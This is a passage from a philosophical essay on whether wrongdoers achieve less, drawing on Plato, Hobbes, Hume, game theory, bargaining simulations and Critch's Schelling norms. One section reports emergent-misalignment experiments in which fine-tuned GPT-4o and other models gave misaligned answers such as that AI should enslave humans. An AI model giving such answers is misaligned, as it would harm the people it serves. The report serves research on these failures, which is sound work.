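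People from very different traditions already agree that health and wealth are good. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. One person might then want to turn life into endless bliss, while another wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

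According to the essay, convergence is more likely if moral realism is true than if it is false, but the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. Everyone might learn it and not be moved by it if externalism is true, or avoid learning it if internalism is true. Most people may also not want to act on whatever they would believe after unlimited reflection. In Forethought's example, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight, and buy the present anyway.

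According to the essay, there is even less reason to expect agreement if there are no moral facts. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sorts of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. A realist can say that these questions have correct answers, but to predict that capable agents will agree on the answers, the realist must also explain how the agents would find them.

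### What trained AI systems show

Heylighen thinks that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models because they learn knowledge and values from the same human texts. Some experiments suggest that the two can be separated fairly easily. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine.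 Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, though 99% were coherent. Coherence is a low standard for competence, but it shows that the models hadn't become too confused to function. The spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects does suggest that these models' values are connected with one another, but that is different from a connection between values and ability.

These experiments are weak evidence about ideal agents, since a defender of the six-step argument can say that the models were not intelligent or rational enough to learn the moral truth or be moved by it. Well-behaved models would be equally weak evidence for the argument, because developers train them to behave well, and that training would have the same effect whether or not there were any moral facts.

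## The argument that success needs cooperation and cooperation needs morality

Even an agent who never learns the moral truth, or learns it and doesn't care, usually needs other people. A king needs soldiers, and a swindler needs customers who believe him. This suggests a more down-to-earth argument for the success claim:

1. Few people can achieve much without help.
2. People help those they trust, and avoid or resist those they don't.
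3. Only people who act morally stay trusted for long.
4. So people who act immorally achieve less.

This argument gives an ordinary cause of failure, and it measures failure by the agent's own goals, which the arguments about wanting and acting had trouble doing. Its weak point is the third premise, because whether people trust a man depends on how he treats them and what they find out about him, and he may treat everyone else very differently.

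### The band of thieves

In the first book of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Thrasymachus maintains that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. He has in mind people who can subjugate whole cities, and considers the profits of pickpockets too small to discuss. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus says it couldn't. Socrates argues that injustice produces factions and hatred, which prevent people from acting together. He concludes that unjust people who have carried out a joint enterprise must have had a little justice among them, and that completely unjust people can't get anything done.

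Thrasymachus agrees mainly to be polite, but Socrates' point about thieves is hard to deny. If each thief expects the others to run off with the silver, they will watch one another instead of the guards.

However, the thieves only have to be just to one another. Their honesty within the band makes them better at robbing everybody else, so Socrates' argument that injustice is weak also implies that it can be strong. Their plan works even though a value system that forbids robbery forbids it, however fairly they divide the proceeds. Socrates has shown at most that complete injustice defeats itself, and hardly anybody is completely unjust.

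Shorey's notes cite John Locke, who thought that outlaws keep faith with one another only as "rules of convenience". Whether the thieves are really being just matters little to the success claim, because dividing the loot fairly keeps the band together whatever their motive. But someone who keeps a rule for convenience will presumably break it when it becomes inconvenient, for instance when he could escape with all the loot.

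Socrates also applies the argument to a single person, saying that injustice within him sets him against himself and makes him unable to act. Korsgaard's account of action draws on this idea. But injustice breaks up a band because its members have separate interests and can withdraw their help, whereas a man's hands still work for him after he uses them to rob a neighbour.

### Hobbes and the Foole

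Thomas Hobbes took up the case of the man with the fast horse in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks' edition). A character he calls the Foole says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole knows that people make agreements and is willing to call breaking them unjust, but he asks why it would be unreasonable to break one when he benefits, especially when the benefit is so great that he no longer has to fear anyone. His main example is getting a kingdom.

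Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already done his share, or where some power exists that can enforce the agreement. If neither side has any security, he thinks there is no valid agreement to break. He then makes two points:

- If an action tends to destroy the person who does it, as far as he can foresee, it was unwise even if some accident makes it turn out well.
- Nobody can survive a war of all against all without confederates. A man who breaks his agreements declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. No group will accept or keep such a man except by mistake, and he can't reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes.

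The second point is persuasive about a Foole who announces his policy or whose confederates catch him. Hobbes writes as though breaking an agreement always amounts to announcing it, but some breaches go unnoticed. Other people's mistakes can also be predictable. A man who has lied successfully to the same guild for twenty years has good reason to expect that it will keep believing him.

Hobbes also says that seizing a kingdom by rebellion is against reason, because nobody can reasonably expect it to succeed and because the usurper teaches others to do the same to him. Macedon's bloody successions fit the second reason fairly well, but one claimant's restraint would not have stopped the others from using violence.

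Even if Hobbes is right, his argument isn't enough to prove the success claim. He admits in his first point that unjust plans sometimes succeed, which the strong version of the claim rules out. He also defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so his argument gives no direct reason against harming a stranger to whom nobody has promised anything.

### The sensible knave

David Hume described a more careful wrongdoer a century later, in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume thought almost every virtue is plainly in a person's interest, since no one gains by being rude, drunken or friendless. He made an exception for justice, by which he mainly meant respecting property and keeping promises. Society would collapse if nobody respected property, but a single theft does it no noticeable harm. A "sensible knave" may therefore follow the general rule that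 honesty is the best policy and take advantage of all the exceptions.

Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy the knave, but he says that honest people have an aversion to treachery that no profit could outweigh, and that they enjoy peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. He adds that knaves intend to cheat moderately and in secret, but give in to some tempting opportunity and permanently lose their reputation. Even if they are never caught, he argues, they have given up their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

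The remarks about peace of mind and gewgaws concern welfare, or what an honest person would want. A knave who wants gewgaws and sleeps well has got what he wanted. Only the remark about temptation bears directly on the success claim. It is hard to cheat only when it is safe, because the people who most want the money are poor judges of the danger. Someone who has lied to his wife, his partner and his bank also has to remember what he told each of them. So never cheating may work better than cheating whenever it seems safe, even for someone who cares only about money.

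But this depends on the knave. A patient man who cheats twice in his life, for large sums, may judge both occasions correctly. Hume says that honest people often have the satisfaction of seeing knaves ruin themselves, but this is weak evidence about knaves in general, since the ones who don't ruin themselves look honest.

### When retaliation is enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to say more exactly when cheating is safe. Suppose two traders exchange goods by post. Each can send what he promised or send a box of stones. One trader's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them:

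| | The other trader is honest | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| He is honest | 3 | 0 |
| He cheats | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader gets more by cheating, 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So if they trade only once and care only about these payoffs, both will cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by being honest.

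Now suppose that after each exchange there is a chance δ that they will trade again. Each trader is honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. The threat is believable, because once a trader expects stones in every box, he does best to send stones himself.

If both stay honest, each expects a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A trader who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty does at least as well when

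3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If the chance of another round is 1/2, honesty and cheating are both worth 6. If it is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. If it is 0.25, honesty is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3. So two selfish traders who expect to keep dealing with each other can have good reason to be honest, without any moral beliefs.

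They can also get stuck in mutual cheating. If each expects stones from the other, neither gains by being the only honest one, however likely another round is. So honesty can last once the threshold is met, but it may never start. Threats of this kind can enforce many other rules, including some very unjust ones.

The result depends on the traders expecting further exchanges. If a trader knows that this is the last exchange, cheating gets him 5 instead of 3, and he loses no future gains by it. If both traders know from the start that there will be exactly ten exchanges, both will cheat in the tenth. Honesty in the ninth then can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so they will cheat in the ninth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier exchange.

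Secrecy also weakens the threat. Suppose a trader can blame the missing goods on a shipwreck, and his partner discovers the truth and retaliates with probability d. Cheating gains the trader 2 immediately. If his partner finds out, he loses 2 in every later round, and when δ is 0.9 he can expect nine later rounds. His expected loss is therefore 18d, so he gains overall by cheating whenever d is below 1/9. Traders who would be honest if cheating were always discovered may cheat if it is discovered only one time in ten.

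The threat disappears when the victim can't retaliate. A tenant with nowhere else to live may have to keep paying a landlord who never repairs the roof. The landlord then gets 5 in every round, and honesty wouldn't give him a higher payoff at any value of δ. Murder also removes the threat of retaliation by the victim, because it leaves no later rounds between them.

Other people may retaliate on the victim's behalf, by refusing to trade with a known cheat or by putting him in prison. Wronging even a very weak person can therefore leave the wrongdoer worse off. But others will retaliate only if they know about the wrong, care enough to act, and don't need the wrongdoer so much that they overlook it.

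### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) without relying on future retaliation. He argued that people choose partners partly by what sort of person they seem to be, so someone who intends to cheat in the last round may be excluded from the start.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves his own goals on each occasion, so he cheats whenever he would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and useful agreements with people he thinks are disposed to keep them too, even when he could gain by cheating. He won't cooperate with anyone he recognises as a straightforward maximiser.

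In Gauthier's example, a person gets 1 for exploiting someone who cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for one of his own kind and gets exploited. If neither of these things happens, nobody cooperates and both get 1/3. The expected payoffs are then:

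- *Constrained maximiser:* 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3. He gains an extra 1/3 when he meets another of his kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser takes him in.
- *Straightforward maximiser:* 1/3 + 2rq/3. He gains an extra 2/3 when he meets a constrained maximiser and deceives him.

Constrained maximisers do better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

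p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population is constrained, r = 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 4.5, and constrained maximisers average 0.45 against 0.40 for straightforward maximisers. If q rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2.25, and straightforward maximisers do better, averaging about 0.47 against 0.42. The ratio has to exceed 11 when only one person in ten is constrained, and it has to exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is constrained.

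Philosophers have debated whether it is rational for a constrained maximiser to keep his agreement when he could gain by cheating. For the success claim, that question matters less than how well the two kinds of people fare. According to the formula, this depends on how well they can tell which kind of person they are dealing with.

Whether the argument works also depends on the individual. In the example where constrained maximisers average 0.45, straightforward maximisers deceive them 20% of the time. An unusually good liar who deceives them 50% of the time would expect 0.50, which is more than anyone else gets on average. If he knows how well he lies, Gauthier's argument gives him no reason to reform.

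The most successful disposition also falls some way short of morality. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson argued that an agent could do better than Gauthier's constrained maximiser by cooperating with people who would otherwise refuse to cooperate and exploiting people who cooperate unconditionally.

Nobody has a selfish reason to make an agreement with people who have nothing to offer and can't take revenge. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and some severely disabled people. In his *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to make humans feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them. If the correct value system forbids cruelty to the helpless, as most people think it does, the need for cooperation doesn't explain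 why anyone who is cruel to them would fail.

### How selfish people do at work

In the models, the answer depends on how often people get caught and how much they need each other, which are empirical matters. Psychologists have studied how well people who are selfish, callous and manipulative do in their careers. These studies mostly measured personality rather than wrongdoing, so the results are only indirectly relevant.

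*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020), the best designed of these studies, followed people for about fourteen years. It used personality tests that American undergraduates and business students had taken before starting their careers. In 2018 the researchers asked 457 of them how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward and punish subordinates, and how high they ranked. A second study, of 214 other graduates, also included ratings from 540 of their coworkers.

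Disagreeable people had gained about as much power as agreeable ones. An extra standard deviation of disagreeableness was associated with 0.05 of a standard deviation more power in the first study and 0.02 in the second, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. For extraversion, the figures were 0.25 and 0.24. Disagreeableness didn't help people gain power in aggressive, backbiting organisations either.

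In the second study, Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but were less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The link between generosity and power gives some support to the second premise of the argument from cooperation, since it suggests that people lose influence when they treat their colleagues badly. But the two tendencies cancelled out, and disagreeable people gained power as often as agreeable ones. If immoral people were generally worse at gaining power, and disagreeableness is a fair sign of immorality, disagreeable people should have gained it less often.

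Intimidation and generosity each went with more power, so the sensible knave might benefit from both by bullying his rivals and looking after his allies. This is speculative, because the study measured behaviour and power at the same time, and having power may itself make people more domineering. The participants had also attended selective American universities, and the study looked at gaining power rather than keeping it.

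One study suggests that ruthlessness doesn't help investors even at hedge funds, where it might be expected to. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2017) coded the body language and expressions of 101 managers in recorded interviews and compared the results with ten years of their funds' returns. According to Fortune (2017), the average return was 7.27% a year, and managers who scored high on psychopathy were 0.88 percentage points behind. At those rates, $1 million grows to about $2.02 million over ten years with an average manager and $1.86 million with one who scored high on psychopathy. In *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors*, Young (2017) reports that earnings were 15% lower for each standard deviation increase in psychopathy, and suggests that bullying managers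 may stifle their teams' ideas.

Yet even the more psychopathic managers in this successful group, at 6.39% a year, did better than the average hedge fund, which returned 4.36% over the same period (HedgeNordic 2017). The study also measured what managers earned for clients, which may differ from what they earned for themselves. Young reports that Machiavellianism, the trait closest to the sensible knave's, had no effect on performance. The period included the global financial crisis, and posture and facial expressions are a crude measure of character.

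The same research group found a similar pattern in politics, where success depends more obviously on other people's help. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, US senators who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to get co-sponsors for their bills.

Studies of pay suggest the opposite. Judge, Livingston and Hurst (2011), in *Do nice guys—and gals—really finish last?*, found that agreeable people earned less than disagreeable ones, especially among men. The Wall Street Journal reported, from an earlier version of the research, that men who scored below average on agreeableness earned about 18% ($9,772 a year) more than more agreeable men, and that the gap for women was about 5%.

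These figures make the effect sound larger than it is. StatsChat's *More mean than average* (2011) points out that the $9,772 is the predicted difference in income between two men who are two standard deviations apart in agreeableness, and only about one random pair in six is further apart than that. The correlations between agreeableness and income in the three data sets were −0.11, −0.19 and −0.14, so agreeableness accounted for between 1% and 3.5% of the variation in income. Education may explain part of the correlation, since better educated people earned more and rated themselves as less agreeable.

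An experiment described in *The truth about nice guys, mean girls, and pay* (Fradera, 2012) makes it more likely that disagreeableness itself has some effect. Researchers asked 480 students to recommend candidates for a management fast track, based on descriptions that differed only in words such as "modest" and "immodest". The students recommended the less agreeable candidates more often, particularly when the candidates were men.

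Bargaining hard over a salary isn't wrong, so the difference in pay between disagreeable and agreeable people doesn't show that morality lowers income. Fradera also reports that disagreeable people cared more about pay and less about relationships, while agreeable people had stronger social networks, more satisfying lives and less stress. Each group may therefore have been getting more of what it wanted, and comparing their incomes measures success by a goal that matters more to disagreeable people.

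The studies show small effects in different directions. Callousness seems to be a slight handicap in some jobs that depend on colleagues, disagreeable people seem to earn slightly more, and neither trait makes much difference to who gets power. A direct test of the success claim would need to compare people who had cheated or betrayed someone with people who had declined the same opportunity, and none of the studies did this.

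### Whose help Archelaus needed

The need for cooperation gives people a reason to follow moral rules when dealing with those whose help or revenge matters to them. This makes the weak version of the success claim plausible for some wrongdoing, such as cheating a business partner one meets every week. It gives little support to the moderate version, which says that some permitted plan always works at least as well as any forbidden one. A man whose rival is weak and friendless may have no permitted plan that works as well as getting rid of him.

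Sometimes cooperation even requires wrongdoing, because whether someone is a good partner depends on what his partners want. A gang may trust a new member more after he has killed a witness for it, and a court official who refuses to forge a document may lose his patron.

Archelaus mostly had to get along with people who could help or hurt him. He kept the goodwill of Athens by selling it timber. If Polus's story is true, he didn't need the goodwill of Alcetas, because Alcetas, once dead, could do nothing to him. His half-brother was about seven and had no army. The boy's mother might have found allies, so Archelaus had a reason to tell her the story about the goose.

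The three men who conspired against Archelaus at court were in a different position, because they could get close to him. Hobbes could fairly say that Archelaus should have expected trouble from wronging his own confederates. But to avoid it, he only needed to treat those three men better. He could have sent Hellanocrates home, let Crataeas marry his daughter and told Euripides to ignore the remark about his breath, and still ruled the kingdom he had killed his uncle, his cousin and his half-brother to get.

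## Whether the norms that pay are the same for all agents

People benefit from following rules because they need others to cooperate with them, but the rules that benefit them may differ from place to place. If treating everyone as an equal helps people succeed in one town and observing caste helps them succeed in the next, people in each town have a selfish reason to follow the local rules. At least one of the two sets of rules would then depart from the one objective system that the success claim is about.

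### Many stable arrangements

The two traders who exchange goods by post have a 0.9 chance, after each exchange, of trading again. If each threatens to respond to cheating by cheating forever, both can do well by being honest, and each expects a total of 30. But suppose they have fallen into a different habit. Trader A sends stones in every odd-numbered exchange and is honest in the others, while trader B always sends the goods he promised. If either departs from this pattern, both cheat from then on.

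A now expects about 40.5 and B about 14.2. B is being exploited, but he would do worse by cheating. He can expect 10 if he sends stones at once, and 12.6 if he waits and cheats in the second exchange. So he keeps complying, and the arrangement is as stable as honesty would be.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are likely enough to meet again and can see what the others have done, any arrangement can be stable as long as it gives each player more, on average, than he could secure if all the others did their worst to him. Either trader can secure 1 per exchange by always cheating. So if further trade is likely enough, an arrangement that gives A an average of 4.3 and B barely more than 1 can be stable.

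In larger groups, other people can make the threats. A village may shun anybody who eats with a member of a lower caste, and also anybody who doesn't join in the shunning. Each villager then has a reason to obey, even if they all privately dislike the rule.

A defender of the success claim could say that these arrangements share one norm, which is to do what one's partners expect. But that would mean the villager who refuses to eat with his neighbour is following objective values, and few moral realists would want to say that.

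### Dividing a cake

The folk theorem shows which arrangements could last, but not which ones people will arrive at. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms studies that question with a simple game. Two people find a chocolate cake that neither has any special claim to. Each writes down the percentage he wants. If the percentages add up to more than 100%, a referee eats the cake. Otherwise each gets what he asked for.

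Almost everybody would claim half, but self-interest doesn't explain why. If you are going to claim two thirds, I do best by claiming one third, since I would get nothing if I asked for more and less if I asked for less. In every pair of positive claims that adds up to 100%, each claim is likewise the best response to the other. Elliott Wagner notes that models of bargaining almost always have infinitely many equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice), and that there is no immediate reason to expect learning or evolution to select the fair one.

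In Skyrms's model, people from a large population meet in random pairs to divide a cake. Each person always demands the same share, and demands that bring in more cake spread. If everyone demands 60%, they all get nothing because each pair demands more than the whole cake, and a newcomer who demands 30% does better. If everyone demands 30%, a slightly greedier newcomer does better. Half is the only demand that a whole population can stably share.

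Mixed populations can also be stable. Suppose the prize is ten dimes, two thirds of the people demand four, and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get four. Those who demand six succeed only when they meet someone who demands four, which is two thirds of the time, so they average four as well. Someone who demanded five would succeed equally often and average only 3.3.

In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Alexander and Skyrms simulated this game from 100,000 random starting populations. In each generation, they multiplied the share of people making each demand by the ratio of that demand's average payoff to the population's average. The last column below follows because both demands in a stable mixture must have the same average payoff.

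| Final demands | Starting points | Average dimes per person in each meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 | 1 |

About 62% of the starting points led to equal division, and very unequal outcomes were rare. The figure stayed between 57% and 63% in variations that changed how finely the prize could be divided.

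Occasional experiments or mistakes could in principle move a population from one of the mixtures to equal division, and in the very long run the population would spend most of its time at equal division. But the move might take an extremely long time to happen. If a population of 10,000 were in the four-six mixture, 1,334 of the roughly 3,333 people who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same moment.

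Someone born into that mixture does worse than others if he insists on an equal share. This doesn't quite refute the moderate version of the success claim, because he can do as well as anyone by demanding four, which wrongs nobody. But demanding four also lets people who demand six get it when they deal with him.

The moderate version is weaker when people can tell each other apart. If landlords always claim seven of ten dimes and tenants always claim three, they waste nothing, and neither side gains by changing its claim alone. If justice requires an equal split, the landlord gets more this way than he would by any just plan.

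### Bargaining with neighbours

Equal division does much better when people deal with the same neighbours repeatedly. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each played with his eight neighbours, then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than he had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about sixteen generations on average. All the exceptions began with fewer than seventeen players demanding half.

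They then checked whether the grid or the copying was responsible. With fixed neighbours, equal division won 9,972 times out of 10,000. When each player got a new random set of neighbours in every generation, equal division won only 6,833 times. A gentler copying rule made little difference to either figure.

A patch of people who demand five grows because of what happens at its edge. Those just inside the patch deal only with others who demand five, and collect 40 dimes from their eight neighbours. In the surrounding population, where everyone demands four or six, someone at the edge who demands six gets nothing from his three neighbours who demand five. Even if his other five neighbours all demand four, he collects only 30. His neighbours at the edge of the patch collect 35, so they have no reason to copy him.

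This is evidence that one rule can win from very different starting points. It also supports the idea that fairness depends on people mostly meeting others like themselves. But in this game no player is stronger, hungrier or better armed than another, and both get nothing if the bargaining fails. Equal division may prevail under these conditions without having any special advantage between unequal players, such as a king and a slave.

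### Schelling goodness

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, looks for common norms among a much more varied population. He relies on Schelling points, named after Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where or when, and both know that the phones are down. Each tries to guess what the other will guess, and they will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join the game, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess.

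Critch applies this to moral questions. A population's Schelling answer to a question is the one most of its members would give if each had to answer separately and all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. In the "cosmic" version, the population is every possible kind of intelligent civilisation. These civilisations share no history, but they know something about the pressures that shape successful civilisations. They can answer only "good" or "bad", where "bad" means that a feature counts against an action, though there can be exceptions.

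His main example is stealing, which he defines, roughly, as taking resources from an agent capable of coordination, without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. He excludes stable predation and parasitism. The argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to argue for a norm against stealing. Anything with plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are, and theft disrupts this. So most civilisations, weighted by population, probably develop some norm against it.
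2. It is hard to argue for the norm that stealing is good. Every part of such a civilisation would have to spend heavily on guarding itself against every other part.
3. Intelligent beings who think about the question will easily notice this difference.
4. Each will expect the others to notice it too, and since they are all trying to match one another, this makes "bad" the obvious choice.
5. So "stealing is bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

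The conclusion is about what these beings would answer in the guessing game, and they could still steal from each other while giving that answer. Critch mentions communities he has known where everyone could have guessed that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were having it. He also accepts that groups sometimes benefit from invading one another.

The success claim also requires showing that agents who ignore Schelling norms usually do worse. Critch gives three reasons why following them helps. Agents who keep to simple, widely recognised norms have more potential partners, and they avoid having to keep dealing with enemies. They also help other civilisations recognise Earth as a promising partner rather than a threat. These reasons are versions of the argument from cooperation, so they are weak in the same cases, such as when nobody finds out about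 the theft. The first two steps don't show that agents who ignore the norms do worse either, because they compare civilisations that condemn theft with civilisations that praise it, while a thief wants to know how he will do in a civilisation that condemns it.

### Theft from outsiders

One commenter on the essay objected that the question about stealing combines two questions. A civilisation that lives by raiding could agree that stealing from its own members is bad but still hold that stealing from outsiders is good. The commenter thought the two questions, asked separately, would attract more natural agreement than a single question about stealing.

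Critch replies that a civilisation of raiders already accepts the norm against stealing but applies it only to its own members. Groups belong to larger systems, which can flourish through trade or collapse through internal conflict, so theft between groups is like theft between members of one group. He expects norms that work at every level to be more common among large civilisations, and large civilisations make up more of the population. Even the raiders could see that "bad" is the expected answer to whether stealing is good or bad. He concedes that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders, the answer might be outsiders.

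The appeal to larger systems is persuasive where the groups keep dealing with one another and something punishes raiders. But the commenter who raised the objection replied that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales. A raiding tribe that has conquered every tribe within reach no longer belongs to any larger system that could punish it.

Wei Dai doubted that the question would occur to every civilisation. When he uses AI programs to write code, he often shuts one down and reassigns its resources, and nobody calls this theft. A civilisation of countless agents serving one central intelligence might treat its members the same way and consider asking permission a waste of time. In his view, people condemn stealing because they have conflicting values and can't simply create new agents that share their own. Critch asked whether programs that their user interrupts so freely are separate agents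 or just parts of a larger one. If they are just parts, the norm against stealing may still hold between separate agents, but its importance then depends on how many of them a civilisation contains, and a conqueror can reduce that number.

### Bargains between agents who never meet

Schelling norms might still matter to agents who expect to meet and need one another's help. A more radical proposal is that agents could keep a bargain with others they will never meet or hear from. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply C to give every other participant $2, or D to get $5 himself. They can't communicate, each cares only about his own money, and the letter tells them they were chosen because they think alike.

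Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying D. But they get $38 each if everybody replies C and only $5 each if everybody replies D. Hofstadter thought people in this position should reply C, because the reasoning that leads one of them to an answer will probably lead the others to the same one. Suppose someone's choice of C makes it more likely, by x, that each of the other nineteen has chosen C. He then expects an extra 19 × $2 × x = $38x from them and gives up $5, so C is the better choice if x is more than about 13 percentage points.

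Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one person's letter has no effect on what the others write. Oesterheld agrees that the choice doesn't cause the others to cooperate, but thinks it is still evidence about what they will do. He expects this to matter little on Earth, since people usually have better evidence about one another. It could matter much more if the universe is large enough to contain many distant civilisations, some of which reason as we do.

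In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by her own standards, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art but also of misery, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause, because her own generosity is evidence that the other is generous too. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's goals, with the weights set so that each gains equally from the compromise. In his essay "The Hour I First Believed", the writer Scott Alexander imagines superintelligences in different universes bargaining their way to a common system of values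 that resembles a moral law laid down by God.

A shared, impartial goal looks a lot like morality, and even requires agents to help others who can never return the favour. But the bargain benefits only other agents who reason in this way. A creature that can't do so gets protection only if some party to the bargain cares about it. The bargain also requires agents to care about what happens in places they will never see. If Archelaus wanted only the throne of Macedon, nobody in another galaxy could help him, and he had no reason to help them.

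### The same behaviour with different goals

If powerful agents everywhere reached such a bargain, they might all behave alike. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* asked whether this would contradict his thesis that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, since they would all end up pursuing an average of everyone's goals. Another reader answered that their behaviour would converge but their goals would still differ. A paperclip maximizer that builds art galleries as its side of a bargain still wants only paperclips. It builds the galleries because it expects more paperclips to exist elsewhere as a result.

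The readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the results would be basically the same. Another replied that if goals converged, people wouldn't have to worry about building an AI with the wrong goals, but if only behaviour converged, every agent with bad goals would make the common behaviour worse. For example, suppose ten equally powerful civilisations agree to divide their efforts in proportion to how many of them want each thing. Seven want gardens and three want monuments to themselves, so all ten spend 70% of their efforts on gardens. If one of the seven had wanted monuments instead, all ten would spend only 60% on gardens. A third reader similarly said that an agent's goals might make little difference to what happens in its own world, but across all the worlds they would make about as much difference as its resources allowed.

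This kind of trade requires agents to have different goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that if everyone's values fully converged, people would spend all their resources on those values and would not need to trade. This requirement is also why Dai left such bargains out of his list of metaethical alternatives, which is about what agents should value.

The success claim would hold if agents who refused the bargain got less of what they wanted, even if agents' goals didn't converge. But agents with terrible goals could also join, and the bargain would then help them achieve those goals.

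### Moral facts or facts about power

A moral realist could see these results as discoveries of moral facts, since no single agent decides which arrangements are stable, just as no single buyer decides the price of wheat. Critch says that his framework doesn't assume moral realism but arguably yields a limited form of it, because the correct Schelling answer for a given population is the same whichever member one asks. He adds that this limited form depends on there being minds that judge.

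Schelling answers depend on who is in the population, just as the price of wheat depends on what all the buyers want. For example, one commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life said that he would have gone first to the square in front of Notre-Dame. That dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to use these norms in the success claim, since the realist's moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Critch suggests that people who disagree about which beings to count could ask all the beings on someone's list for their own lists, average these, and repeat until the result settles. Another commenter worried that it would settle on beings who count only themselves, because they would receive weight from the others and give none back.

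There are objective facts about bargaining. It is a mathematical truth that B can't gain by rebelling in the traders' unequal arrangement, and a naturalist could say that moral facts are of this kind. But these are facts about what happens given the traders' payoffs, which depend partly on power. If B could find another supplier, he could refuse to accept so little. A naturalist who identifies justice with whatever arrangement is stable has to say that the exploitation is just until B finds one. Identifying justice only with the arrangements that equals would reach makes the theory much more attractive, but the naturalist can then no longer be sure that acting justly is in an agent's interest when the parties aren't equals.

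One commenter challenged Critch with another Schelling answer, that it is good to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power. Critch disagreed, though he was less confident than he was about stealing, and he made an exception for beings whom nobody powerful is willing to defend. The commenter replied that there are plenty of those. Outside that exception, Critch thinks sentient beings would generally want a norm of mercy as something like insurance, to protect them if they ever became powerless.

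A norm of mercy that serves as insurance appeals most to people who think they might need mercy. A merchant who could lose his ships has a reason to support mercy towards debtors. A farmer has no such reason to support mercy towards chickens, because he doesn't expect to become one. If Polus was right that Archelaus was born a slave, the young Archelaus had a strong reason to want masters to be merciful. Once he was powerful enough to throw a seven-year-old boy into a well, he was much less likely to need mercy from anyone as weak as the boy.

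## Whether competition and history select for good values

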